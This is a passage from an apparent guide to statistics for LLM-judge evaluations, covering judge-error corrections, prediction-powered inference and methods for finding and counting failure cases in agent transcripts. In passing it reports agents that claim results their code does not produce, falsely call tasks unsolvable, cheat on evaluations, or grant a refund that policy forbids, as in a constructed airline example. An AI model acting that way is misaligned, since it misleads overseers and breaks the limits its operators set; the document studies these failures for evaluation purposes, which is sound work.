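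Their main validation result is an AC1 of 0.70 between the judge and the human majority. They chose AC1 because most replies were unbiased. The published figures imply that the judge and the human majority both found bias in roughly 10 of the 125 replies, and that only one of them found it in about 26 more. These 36 replies matter most for estimating how often chatbots express bias, and the judge and the human majority disagreed on most of them. The three people agreed with each other only slightly better than the judge agreed with their majority. The AC1 among the three was 0.76, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.35. An unclear definition of bias may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

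A second look can still help find careless labels and unclear rules. To keep it fair, an evaluator can mix in replies on which everyone agreed, show arguments for both labels without revealing which label came from the judge, and use people who didn't label the replies the first time. The main agreement figure in the report should be the one from before the second look.

### How often evaluators check their judges

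Many papers skip validation. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on measuring a model's uncertainty about the text it generates, published from 2020 to 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. Such studies require knowing which answers are correct, and 61 of the papers used automated grading to find out. Only 14 of the 61, or 23%, checked the grading against human judgments.

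"Automated" here includes exact matching and measures of word overlap, and only 26 of the 67 papers used an LLM judge, so the figure isn't a validation rate for LLM judges. The survey also covers only one research topic, and other fields may do better or worse.

Ilia and Aziz also tested the effect of poor grading. They ranked seven measures of uncertainty by how well each predicted correct answers, first with human marks and then with automated ones. Under the worst automated graders, the measure that ranked first with human marks often fell to between fourth and sixth place. A grader's quality only roughly predicted how much it distorted the ranking, because the distortion also depended on which answers it got wrong. An evaluator who has human labels can therefore use them to repeat the study's main comparison, as well as to calculate kappa, and check whether the conclusion holds.

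## Correcting a score for judge error

If an evaluator knows how often an LLM judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers, they can calculate the true score from the judged one. The evaluator estimates those error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that people and the judge have labeled. The correction removes the judge's bias but widens the confidence interval, sometimes so much that the human labels alone would have given a more precise score. It can also mislead if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

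### From the judged score back to the true one

Let θ be the true share of correct answers, and let Se and Sp be the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge accepts a share Se of the correct answers and a share 1 − Sp of the wrong ones, so the expected judged score is

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimate in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

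Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 600 of 1,000 answers. The corrected score is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 50%. If 500 answers are correct, the judge accepts 450 of them and wrongly accepts 150 of the other 500, which gives the observed 600.

The same judge overstates low scores and understates high ones:

| True score | Expected judged score |
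|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

At a true score of 75%, the two kinds of error cancel out. Of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 75 of the 250 wrong ones and rejects 75 of the 750 correct ones. The judge's score is too high when the true score is below 75% and too low when it is above. For any judge, the errors cancel out at a true score of (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)).

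The table also shows that the judge shrinks differences. A true gap of 10 points becomes a judged gap of 6, because the gap is multiplied by Se + Sp − 1 = 0.6, a quantity known as *Youden's J*. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. The correction divides by J, which restores the true gap but also magnifies every error in the inputs.

### An interval that includes calibration error

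The inputs p, Se and Sp are all estimates. With n judged answers, and with m_right correct and m_wrong wrong answers in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_wrong + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m_right ) / J²

If the calibration set in the example has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the three terms are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225. Their sum divided by 0.36 is 0.00275, so the standard error is 5.2 points and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. An evaluator who ignored judge error would report an interval of 57% to 63%, which excludes the corrected score of 50%.

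Lee and colleagues also add a few invented observations to each estimate, much as the Agresti-Coull interval does. This barely changes the result in the example, but it helps when the calibration set is small.

The calibration set accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the example. Running the judge on a million answers instead of 1,000 would only narrow the interval to about 41%–59%. Narrowing it further requires more human labels or a better judge.

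Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true scores between 0 and 100%. The corrected interval's coverage was close to 95% at every true score, while the uncorrected interval's was near zero at all but a few. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, coverage was between 95% and 99% for six older models. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

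### Which answers to label, and whether to use the judge

An evaluator with a fixed number of human labels can sometimes choose how many to spend on correct answers and how many on wrong ones. Lee and colleagues show that for an accurate judge the interval is shortest when

m_wrong / m_right ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

In the example, the ratio is 1.15, or 107 wrong answers to 93 correct ones, so an even split is nearly as good. If the judge had accepted 80% of the answers, the rule would give 60 wrong and 140 correct, which narrows the interval from ±9.5 points to ±8.7. A pilot of about ten labels of each kind provides the rough error rates used in the rule.

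Nobody knows which answers are wrong until people have labelled them. Labelling mostly the answers that the judge rejected would find wrong answers quickly, but it would make the judge's specificity look too high, because the sample would rarely include wrong answers that the judge had accepted. Labelling answers at random until there are enough right and wrong ones is safer, as is using answers that people have already labelled for another purpose.

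If the 200 calibration answers are a random sample of the tested model's own answers, people have already measured its score directly. They marked 100 of the 200 as correct, which gives 50% with an interval of ±6.9 points. The evaluator in this example would do better to use that score and ignore the judge, because the corrected judge score has an interval of ±10.3 points, and even an unlimited number of judged answers would only narrow it to ±8.9.

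Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge score is the more precise of the two. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge can mark unlimited answers and the calibration set is large, the judge does not help at any true score unless both rates exceed about 85%. At 90%, it helps for true scores between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier benchmark for judges.

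### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen estimate uses human labels only to measure the judge and ignores what they show directly about the model's score. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information:

1. Draw a random sample of the model's answers and have people mark them.
2. Run the judge on these answers and on all the others.
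3. For each labelled answer, subtract the judge's mark from the human mark, and average the differences.
4. Add this average to the judge's score on the unlabelled answers.

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 1,000 unlabelled answers. In a random sample of 200 others, people accept 100 and the judge accepts 120, of which 90 are correct and 30 are wrong. The judge's acceptance rate in the sample is 10 points higher than the human rate, so the corrected score is 60% − 10% = 50%.

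The variance is p(1 − p)/n plus the variance of the differences divided by the number of labels. The difference is −1 for the 30 wrong acceptances, +1 for the 10 wrong rejections and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. The standard error is √(0.24/1000 + 0.19/200), or 3.4 points.

A refinement called *PPI++* decides how much weight to give the judge. It starts from the human average on the labelled answers and adds

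λ × (judge's score on the unlabelled answers − judge's score on the labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best value depends on how strongly the human and judge marks are correlated, and software estimates it from the data. In the example it is about 0.52. The labelled sample in this constructed case mirrors the unlabelled answers exactly, so every correction gives 50% and only the intervals differ:

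| Method | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | 60% | 57.0% to 63.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% | 39.7% to 60.3% |
| 200 human labels alone | 50% | 43.1% to 56.9% |
| PPI | 50% | 43.2% to 56.8% |
| PPI++ | 50% | 44.3% to 55.7% |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For right-or-wrong marks, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be, matching *maximum likelihood*, which estimates the true score and error rates by finding the values that make all the observed marks most probable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses maximum likelihood and adds a version for judges whose error rates vary between groups of outputs.

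Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They treated 10% of the votes as human labels and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected interval never contained the true win rate. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

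But 41 to 49 human votes alone would give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. PPI++ removed the bias of these judges, but it apparently didn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

### How many human labels a judge can save

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between human and judge marks. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that would be as informative as m labels plus the judge's marks on all N answers:

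effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

In the example, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 human labels among 1,200 judged answers give about the same precision as 291 human labels alone. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where using the judge is equivalent to having roughly 50% more human labels. Below 0.2, the evaluator should drop the judge and use only the human labels. Arawjo's software does not apply PPI with fewer than 15 labels per model, and the recommended minimum is 30.

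Perfect agreement on a small labelled sample causes the same problem as a score of 10 out of 10. The correction is zero, and the interval is calculated as if the judge never made mistakes. Arawjo suggests adding one invented wrong acceptance and one invented wrong rejection to the sample for each model, and disclosing them.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. With m human labels, the effective number of labels can't exceed m / (1 − ρ²) even with unlimited judged answers, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. They show that ρ² is at most one half for such a judge.

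Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge misgrades 100 of the answers. If the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 correct ones, ρ² is 0.44 and each human label counts as 1.8 labels. If it accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, each human label counts as only 1.25, even though the judge agrees with the human on 90% of answers in both cases. When a model rarely fails, even a few judge errors are enough to obscure the failures.

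The proof relies on several conditions:

- Marks are right or wrong, and the evaluator picks the answers to label at random.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the marks, so it can't exploit the content of the questions.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers.

Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that return a probability, but only for PPI. On MMLU, they used one model's answers to mark another's. With yes/no marks, the factor exceeded two only when much stronger models judged Llama 2 7B. With probabilities, it also slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models an evaluator uses.

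The last condition often doesn't hold, which helps the evaluator. Checking an answer against a reference is usually easier than producing it, so the judge may make far fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes a tenth as many, the limit rises from 2 to 20. The limit of 2 therefore matters most for difficult work without a reference answer, where human labels also tend to cost the most.

### Reusing labels from another model

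PPI needs fresh human labels for every model. The Rogan-Gladen estimate can reuse existing labels if the judge's error rates stay the same, which is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer it.

Suppose the calibration answers came from an older model that was right 75% of the time. People and the judge both accept 75% of that model's answers, so PPI estimates a bias of zero and leaves the new model's score at 60%. PPI++ gives about 68%, even further from the correct 50%, because it starts from the older model's score. Rogan-Gladen still gives 50%, because it takes only the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the old labels.

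Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that PPI++ can be adapted for reuse by setting λ to 1/J. But this turns it into the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which also relies on error rates staying the same.

Lee and colleagues defend that assumption on the grounds that evaluators use the same judge and prompt for both sets of answers. The same judge can still have different error rates for different models, for instance if it favours long answers and one model writes longer ones. In the Arena study, GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 0.74 when Claude Opus 4 faced Gemini 2.5 Flash but 0.44 when it faced Qwen3-235B. Each estimate comes from fewer than 50 labels, so some of the difference may be chance.

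### When error rates differ between models

Suppose models A and B both answer 70% of items correctly. The judge accepts 95% of correct answers from either model, but it also accepts 10% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| Judged score | 69.5% | 75.5% | 6 points |
| Corrected with shared error rates | 66.0% | 74.0% | 8 points |
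| Corrected with separate error rates | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |

With 1,000 items per model, the false gap of 6 points is about three standard errors, so it would look highly significant. The shared correction, which uses the average specificity of 0.8 for both models, widens the gap because it divides it by a J of 0.75. Unequal error rates can also hide a real difference. If A's true score were 77%, its judged score would be about 75.5%, the same as B's.

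In an extreme case the ranking reverses completely. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that marks two-option questions by comparing each model's answer with its own. The models in their example correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model receives the lowest score.

Fiedler found a reversal on real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and two judges marked the answers. On biology, Gemma 3's true lead was 4.8 points. The table shows its estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals.

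| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The uncorrected estimates were already wrong in direction, and correcting them with shared error rates made their error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. Separate error rates removed the false certainty but gave intervals too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ got the direction right, and it overstated the lead by about 9 or 10 points. Youden's J for Gemma 3's answers was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when J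 is that low, so an unrepresentative set of labels may explain why it was off by a similar amount with both judges.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and giving an interval for the difference in J. On biology, an evaluator who ran this check would have seen a problem, since the intervals excluded zero with both judges. On mathematics, the intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points when the models were almost exactly tied, and the intervals for both of those gaps excluded a tie. Passing the check is therefore not enough to justify sharing labels. The check also needs human labels for every model, so sharing then saves much less labeling.

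A judge that agrees closely with people can still give misleading comparisons. Dorner and colleagues show that if an evaluator knows only that the judge agrees with people on 95% of each model's answers, the judge's scores can rank two models in the wrong order even when their true scores differ by almost 10 points. In one set of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false positives in about 37% of comparisons between equally good conditions.

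The same difficulty arises when a study compares prompts instead of models. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, then used different follow-up prompts to see which led to unsupported claims. An automatic scorer marked the replies by fixed rules and sent ambiguous ones to an LLM judge. In a balanced check of 288 replies, the scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

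Those rates come from only 48 replies per prompt, and a test across all six prompts didn't rule out equal error rates (p = 0.11). A second check is more convincing because it used the same 300 combinations of model and question for both prompts in each comparison. According to the automatic scorer, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one. Labels from a separate language model put the increase at 2.3 points, with an interval from −3.2 to 7.8. The difference between the two estimates was 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8.

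Crayton collected no human labels. Scores from a second language model also gave an increase of 2.3 points, but the two models could share a bias, so the study shows that the result depends on the scorer but not which scorer is right. In another comparison, Crayton also tried a separate Rogan-Gladen correction for each prompt. This gave an increase of 3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

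An evaluator can avoid assuming equal error rates by applying PPI directly to the difference between two models' scores. People mark both models' answers to the same random sample of items. For each of these items, the evaluator subtracts the judge's difference from the human difference, then adds the average result to the judge's difference across all items. This adjusts for a judge that is more lenient towards one model, whatever the reason.

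Arawjo demonstrates this with constructed data for two versions of a tool that gives users written feedback after practice job interviews, one of which writes shorter and plainer feedback. The judge favored longer feedback and scored the plain version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The judge's agreement with human marks was high, at 0.83 out of a perfect 1. After people had marked 15 items for each version, PPI estimated that the plain version was 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Arawjo had given the plain version a true gain of 1.5 points and the judge a length bias that almost exactly cancelled it. The example therefore shows that PPI can recover a difference masked by judge bias, but not how often this masking occurs with real judges.

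## How failure cases are found, named and counted

A correction for judge error estimates how many answers were wrong, but it doesn't show which ones or why. Someone has to read transcripts to find that out. Striking failures are often easy to find this way, but to say how common they are, an evaluator also needs a written definition of the failure and a fair way of choosing which transcripts to read.

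### What a failure case contains

A good entry lets a reader find the run and check the verdict. This constructed example comes from an imaginary test of an airline's customer-service agent:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and run | Item refund-0417, run 3 of 5, with a link to the transcript |
| Model and settings | Model name and version, temperature 0.3, limit of 50 steps, scaffold version |
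| Expected behaviour | Decline the refund. Policy section 4 ends refunds 24 hours after booking. |
| Decisive excerpt | Step 6: the agent notes that the booking is 30 hours old and declines. Step 14: after the customer's third request, it issues a refund of $412. |
| Grader's decision | Fail, because the database shows a refund |
| Category | Policy violation under pressure |
| Suspected cause | Section 7 allows "exceptional" refunds without defining them. Not yet tested. |
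| Severity | High: the airline can't recall the money |
| Recurrence | 3 of 5 runs on this item |
| How chosen | One of 100 failures drawn at random from 1,700 |

The category describes what happened, while the suspected cause is a guess that the evaluator could test by deleting section 7 and rerunning the item. The refund recurred in three of five runs, so it wasn't a fluke, but five runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 23% to 88%. Severity has its own field because a pass/fail score doesn't record it.

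Some failures aren't visible in the agent's final answer. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research tasks, points out that an agent may report a result its own code doesn't produce. An excerpt that shows this failure has to include both the claim and the file that contradicts it.

### Seven steps, with refusals as the example

Dubois and colleagues divide transcript analysis into seven steps: defining the purpose, building a database, reading transcripts, refining the question, developing a scanner, validating it and analysing the results. A *scanner* is an automated check that searches transcripts for a stated behaviour by matching text or asking a language model. Their guide comes from the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts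 from AI Agent Evaluations*, the centre contributed lessons from its own research, which includes using scanners to catch agents that cheat.

The worked example is a quality check on the Cybench evaluation with the unexpectedly low scores. The researchers wanted to find out whether the scores could be trusted as a measure of hacking ability. They first wrote down the setup. Each puzzle had ten runs, for a total of 400, and each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens. Steps, time and guesses were unlimited, so limits on them couldn't explain the low scores.

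To build the database, researchers gathered transcripts from several sets of security puzzles, removed incomplete runs and checked that each combination of model and evaluation had the same number of transcripts. This left 1,247 transcripts from four models. Removing incomplete runs can hide failures, such as an agent crashing its own environment, so a report should give the number removed.

The researchers noticed the refusals while reading low-scoring transcripts. To see how common refusals were, they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but further reading showed that it missed others. The wording of refusals varied, especially across model generations, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. The search would miss an agent that writes "I'll leave it there" or quietly starts on something else. It can also flag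 transcripts that contain no refusal, such as one in which an agent calls a piece of code dangerous and then exploits it.

The researchers then narrowed the original question, whether the evaluation had worked, to whether refusals were causing the failures. They listed signs to look for, which included changing the subject as well as saying no. For the scanner, they used a language model and four categories:

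| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| No refusal | The agent earnestly tries to solve the task |
| Partial refusal | It shows some refusal but makes meaningful progress |
| Indirect refusal | It avoids the task without explicitly refusing |
| Critical refusal | It refuses persistently and never attempts the task |

The definitions depend on what the agent did as well as what it wrote, which a keyword search can't capture. The scanner had to read whole transcripts because some agents refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the scanner sometimes carried on with the security task instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers made its role clearer in the prompt. Dubois and colleagues advise asking a scanner to explain its verdict before giving it and to cite the relevant messages, since scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

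To validate the scanner, one of the researchers labelled 400 transcripts by hand. The scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for whether a refusal occurred, and it chose the right one of the four labels for 396 transcripts (99.0%, with a 95% interval of 97.5% to 99.6%). The guide mentions both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 in connection with these figures, so it is unclear which model produced them. These results are excellent, but refusals are fairly objective, and a scanner for something vaguer, such as poor planning, may do much worse.

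During validation, the researchers also found that their definitions did not cover some agents that gave up while claiming that the puzzle was unsolvable or the software environment was broken. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the validation set again. The second test is weaker evidence, because the new wording came partly from the same transcripts.

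Labelling every transcript let the researchers count refusals by model. An evaluator can also use the labels to rerun the refused items or test whether some puzzles lead to more refusals than others.

### How much proof a claim needs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes four principles: choose a goal, check that the logs are complete enough for it, validate the labels against human judgments, and relate the labels to the scores. The paper goes further than the seven steps on three points.

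The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the question. To find out whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, an evaluator needs only a few confirmed incidents. False alarms do little harm because a person can check each incident the scanner flags, so the evaluator should tune the scanner to miss as few as possible. Estimating a rate, or a link between a behaviour and success, requires controlling both false alarms and missed cases.

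When a failure is rare, even an accurate scanner can flag more false cases than real ones. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain the failure, and a scanner catches 95% of them and correctly clears 99% of the others, it flags 95 real cases and 99 false ones. A person can check those 194 transcripts in a few days. If the scanner's count were published unchecked, the reported failure rate would be nearly double the true one.

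For validation, Kirgis and colleagues ask for human labels on transcripts that nobody used to refine the definitions. This avoids the weakness in the second refusal test.

Their last principle is to compare how common a behaviour is in passing and failing runs. If nearly all cheating occurs in runs that failed anyway, it has hardly inflated the score. If a supposed cause of failure is more common in passing runs, the definition may be poor or the grader may be wrong. A *risk ratio* measures the link between a behaviour and success. If agents succeed in 10 of 40 runs with the behaviour and in 80 of 160 without it, the ratio is 25% / 50% = 0.5.

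A behaviour with a ratio of 0.5 may be more common on hard items, so the ratio doesn't show that the behaviour halves the chance of success. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites an analysis of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which the often-reported link between long runs and failure reversed once they took task difficulty into account. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend using mixed models for such comparisons and running an experiment before making any causal claim.

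### Naming the categories

Evaluators can start from an existing list of failure types or build one from the transcripts. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe the second method for people who build AI products. A person who knows the subject reads at least 30 transcripts and writes free-form notes on what went wrong, usually recording only the first failure in each transcript because it may have caused the later ones. The person then groups the notes into categories, with a language model's help if needed, and counts the failures in each. A language model can then search for more examples, which the person accepts or rejects. The person stops reading when new transcripts no longer add or change a category. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of about 100 varied transcripts.

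That stopping point can come too early to catch rare failures. A failure type that occurs in 2% of transcripts will be missing from a random sample of 100 about 13% of the time.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a useful test of whether a finished list of failure categories leaves anything out. Three annotators described each of 200 randomly chosen failures in their own words before they saw the categories. The researchers then checked how many descriptions fitted a category. Annotators who see the list first may force a new kind of failure into the nearest category.

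Two people rarely apply a category the same way if they have only its name. For "policy violation under pressure", Kirgis and colleagues wrote a decision procedure. The policy must clearly forbid what the customer wants, the customer must push for it, and the agent must then give in. An agent that cancels the wrong booking has also broken the policy, but that failure doesn't belong in this category.

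A category can also look larger in one report than in another because the reports count failures differently, even if the agents behaved identically. *AgentRx* (2026) gives each failed run one label, for its critical failure, so the shares add up to 100%. In the study of communication failures, annotators gave each run every label that applied, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

Careful labelling is slow. The AgentRx team spent 62.5 hours on 170 transcripts, or about 22 minutes each.

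### Which transcripts to read

An evaluator who reads only some of a model's failures must choose them at random to estimate how common each kind is. Suppose a model scores 83% on 10,000 items, and an evaluator reads a random 100 of its 1,700 failures. If 12 are grading errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of grading errors among all failures is 7% to 20%. Correcting all such errors would raise the score by about 2 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.4 points. If the evaluator had picked the 100 failures because they looked odd, the 12 errors would show that the grader makes such mistakes, but not how often.

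An evaluator who deliberately oversamples some kinds of conversation can still report an overall failure rate by weighting the results. Dubois and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for which mental-health crises make up 5% of conversations but matter a great deal. Suppose an evaluator reads 50 crisis conversations and finds 10 failures, then reads 100 others and finds 4. The raw failure rate is 14 of 150, or 9.3%. The weighted rate, which is the figure for the chatbot as a whole, is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.8%.

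Small failure counts need confidence intervals as much as scores do. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, found 13 safety failures in 360 human-rated cases, or 3.6%, with an interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. One version of the system had 6 failures in 72 cases and another had 1 in 72. The interval for the difference between their failure rates runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points. Because that range includes zero, the paper rightly treats the sixfold difference as something to investigate further.

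Evaluators also have to read answers that the judge accepted. In the example of the judge that accepted 600 of 1,000 answers when only 500 were correct, a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong. Someone who read only the rejected answers would find 50 correct ones and conclude that the score of 60% was too low, when it was too high.

A correct pass can still involve a weakness. *Failure as a Process* cites work on "Lucky Passes", in which coding agents reach a working solution through brittle trial and error. Reading successful runs also shows which mistakes matter. The study of communication failures compared failed debates between models with 500 successful ones, which were all annotated without knowing the outcome. An annotator who knows that a run failed may see a fatal error in a step that would look harmless in a successful run.

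### Failures that never appeared

If a test finds no failures, the failure rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is known as the *rule of three*. For 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1%. (This is a one-sided bound. The two-sided Wilson interval for the same result reaches 1.3%.)

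| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces upper bounds on the rate of unobserved failures to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 paper that urged medical researchers to report upper bounds for complications that hadn't yet occurred.

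Many safety tests are too small to detect rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a model producing harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of a perfect result on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

The formula requires independent runs, and repeated attempts at one task aren't independent evidence about other tasks. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and results within a task have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55 independent runs and the bound rises to about 5%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' reports and found that their denominators differed. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single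 task, while Anthropic's denominator was the number of tasks, each attempted 30 times. A published "0%" with no denominator can't be turned into a bound and may not mean zero failures, since 4 in 1,000 also rounds to 0%.

The bound also assumes that the checker would notice every failure. If a scanner catches only 80% of failures, the bound for 300 clean runs rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The same limit applies when an evaluator checks for cases the scanner missed. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, the scanner left 9,806 unflagged. If an evaluator read 300 of these and found no failures, there could still be nearly 100 missed failures, although the true number is 5. For rare behaviours, Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader scanner, such as one that flags any use of the internet, and then looking for cheating among the flagged transcripts.

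### Sorting failures automatically

Language models can now write the notes and build the categories themselves. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) had a model explain each failed answer in a sentence or two. The model then went through the explanations one by one, added each to an existing group or started a new one, and produced a list of failure types with counts.

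The researchers compared the results with their own notes on 297 failures from 12 datasets. GPT-4o's explanation matched the human one in 66% of cases, ranging from 19% on questions from a lifestyle forum to 94% on turning pizza orders into code-like commands. Another language model judged whether the explanations matched, and such models were right 85% to 90% of the time in a check on 50 cases.

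GPT-4o often attributed failures to the model under test when the cause was something else. When an ambiguous question had two valid answers, it reported that the response lacked the expected term. In another case, the response failed a text match because it gave a name in English and the reference gave it in Russian. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra words in the response, which can't make a text match fail. Such mistakes hide faults in the benchmark, which are among the main things a failure analysis should find.

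Grouping failures was less reliable than explaining them. The *adjusted Rand index* measures how closely two groupings agree, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. GPT-4o's groups scored 0.73 on artificial data, which the researchers made by rewording a known set of problems, but only 0.14 against human groups on real failures. Some of that gap exists because grouping is subjective, and one person may split a group that another would keep whole. Newer models would probably write better explanations, but grouping would still be subjective.

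*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes ErrorMap, a method for classifying wrong answers with a language model. For each wrong answer, the model receives the question, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against the list and labels the first major error. It then merges the labels into categories. The paper applies this method to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The resulting set of categories, ErrorAtlas, has 17 entries, such as "Computation Error" and "Missing Required Element".

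The main validation figures are better than those for GPT-4o, but they come from easier tests that used no human labels. A second language model accepted 91% of the error analyses, but it was shown each analysis before judging it, whereas Chirkova and colleagues compared explanations that a person and a model had written separately. Given the assigned category and one other picked at random, the second model chose the assigned one 92% of the time.

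Other checks by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues show how much the output depends on the setup. When they reworded the prompt and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, the two labels named different errors in 25 pairs. When they rebuilt the categories with a different model and half as much data, the new list covered only 52% of the original, though it included eight of the ten most common categories. But ErrorMap's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro was close to the one the benchmark's makers had produced by hand. Totals can agree even when many individual labels are wrong, because the mistakes partly cancel out.

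Automated sorting is useful for making a first list of categories and finding transcripts worth reading. A published count needs human labels on a random sample, and the corrections for judge error apply to it as they do to a score.

### Cherry-picking and the choice of definitions

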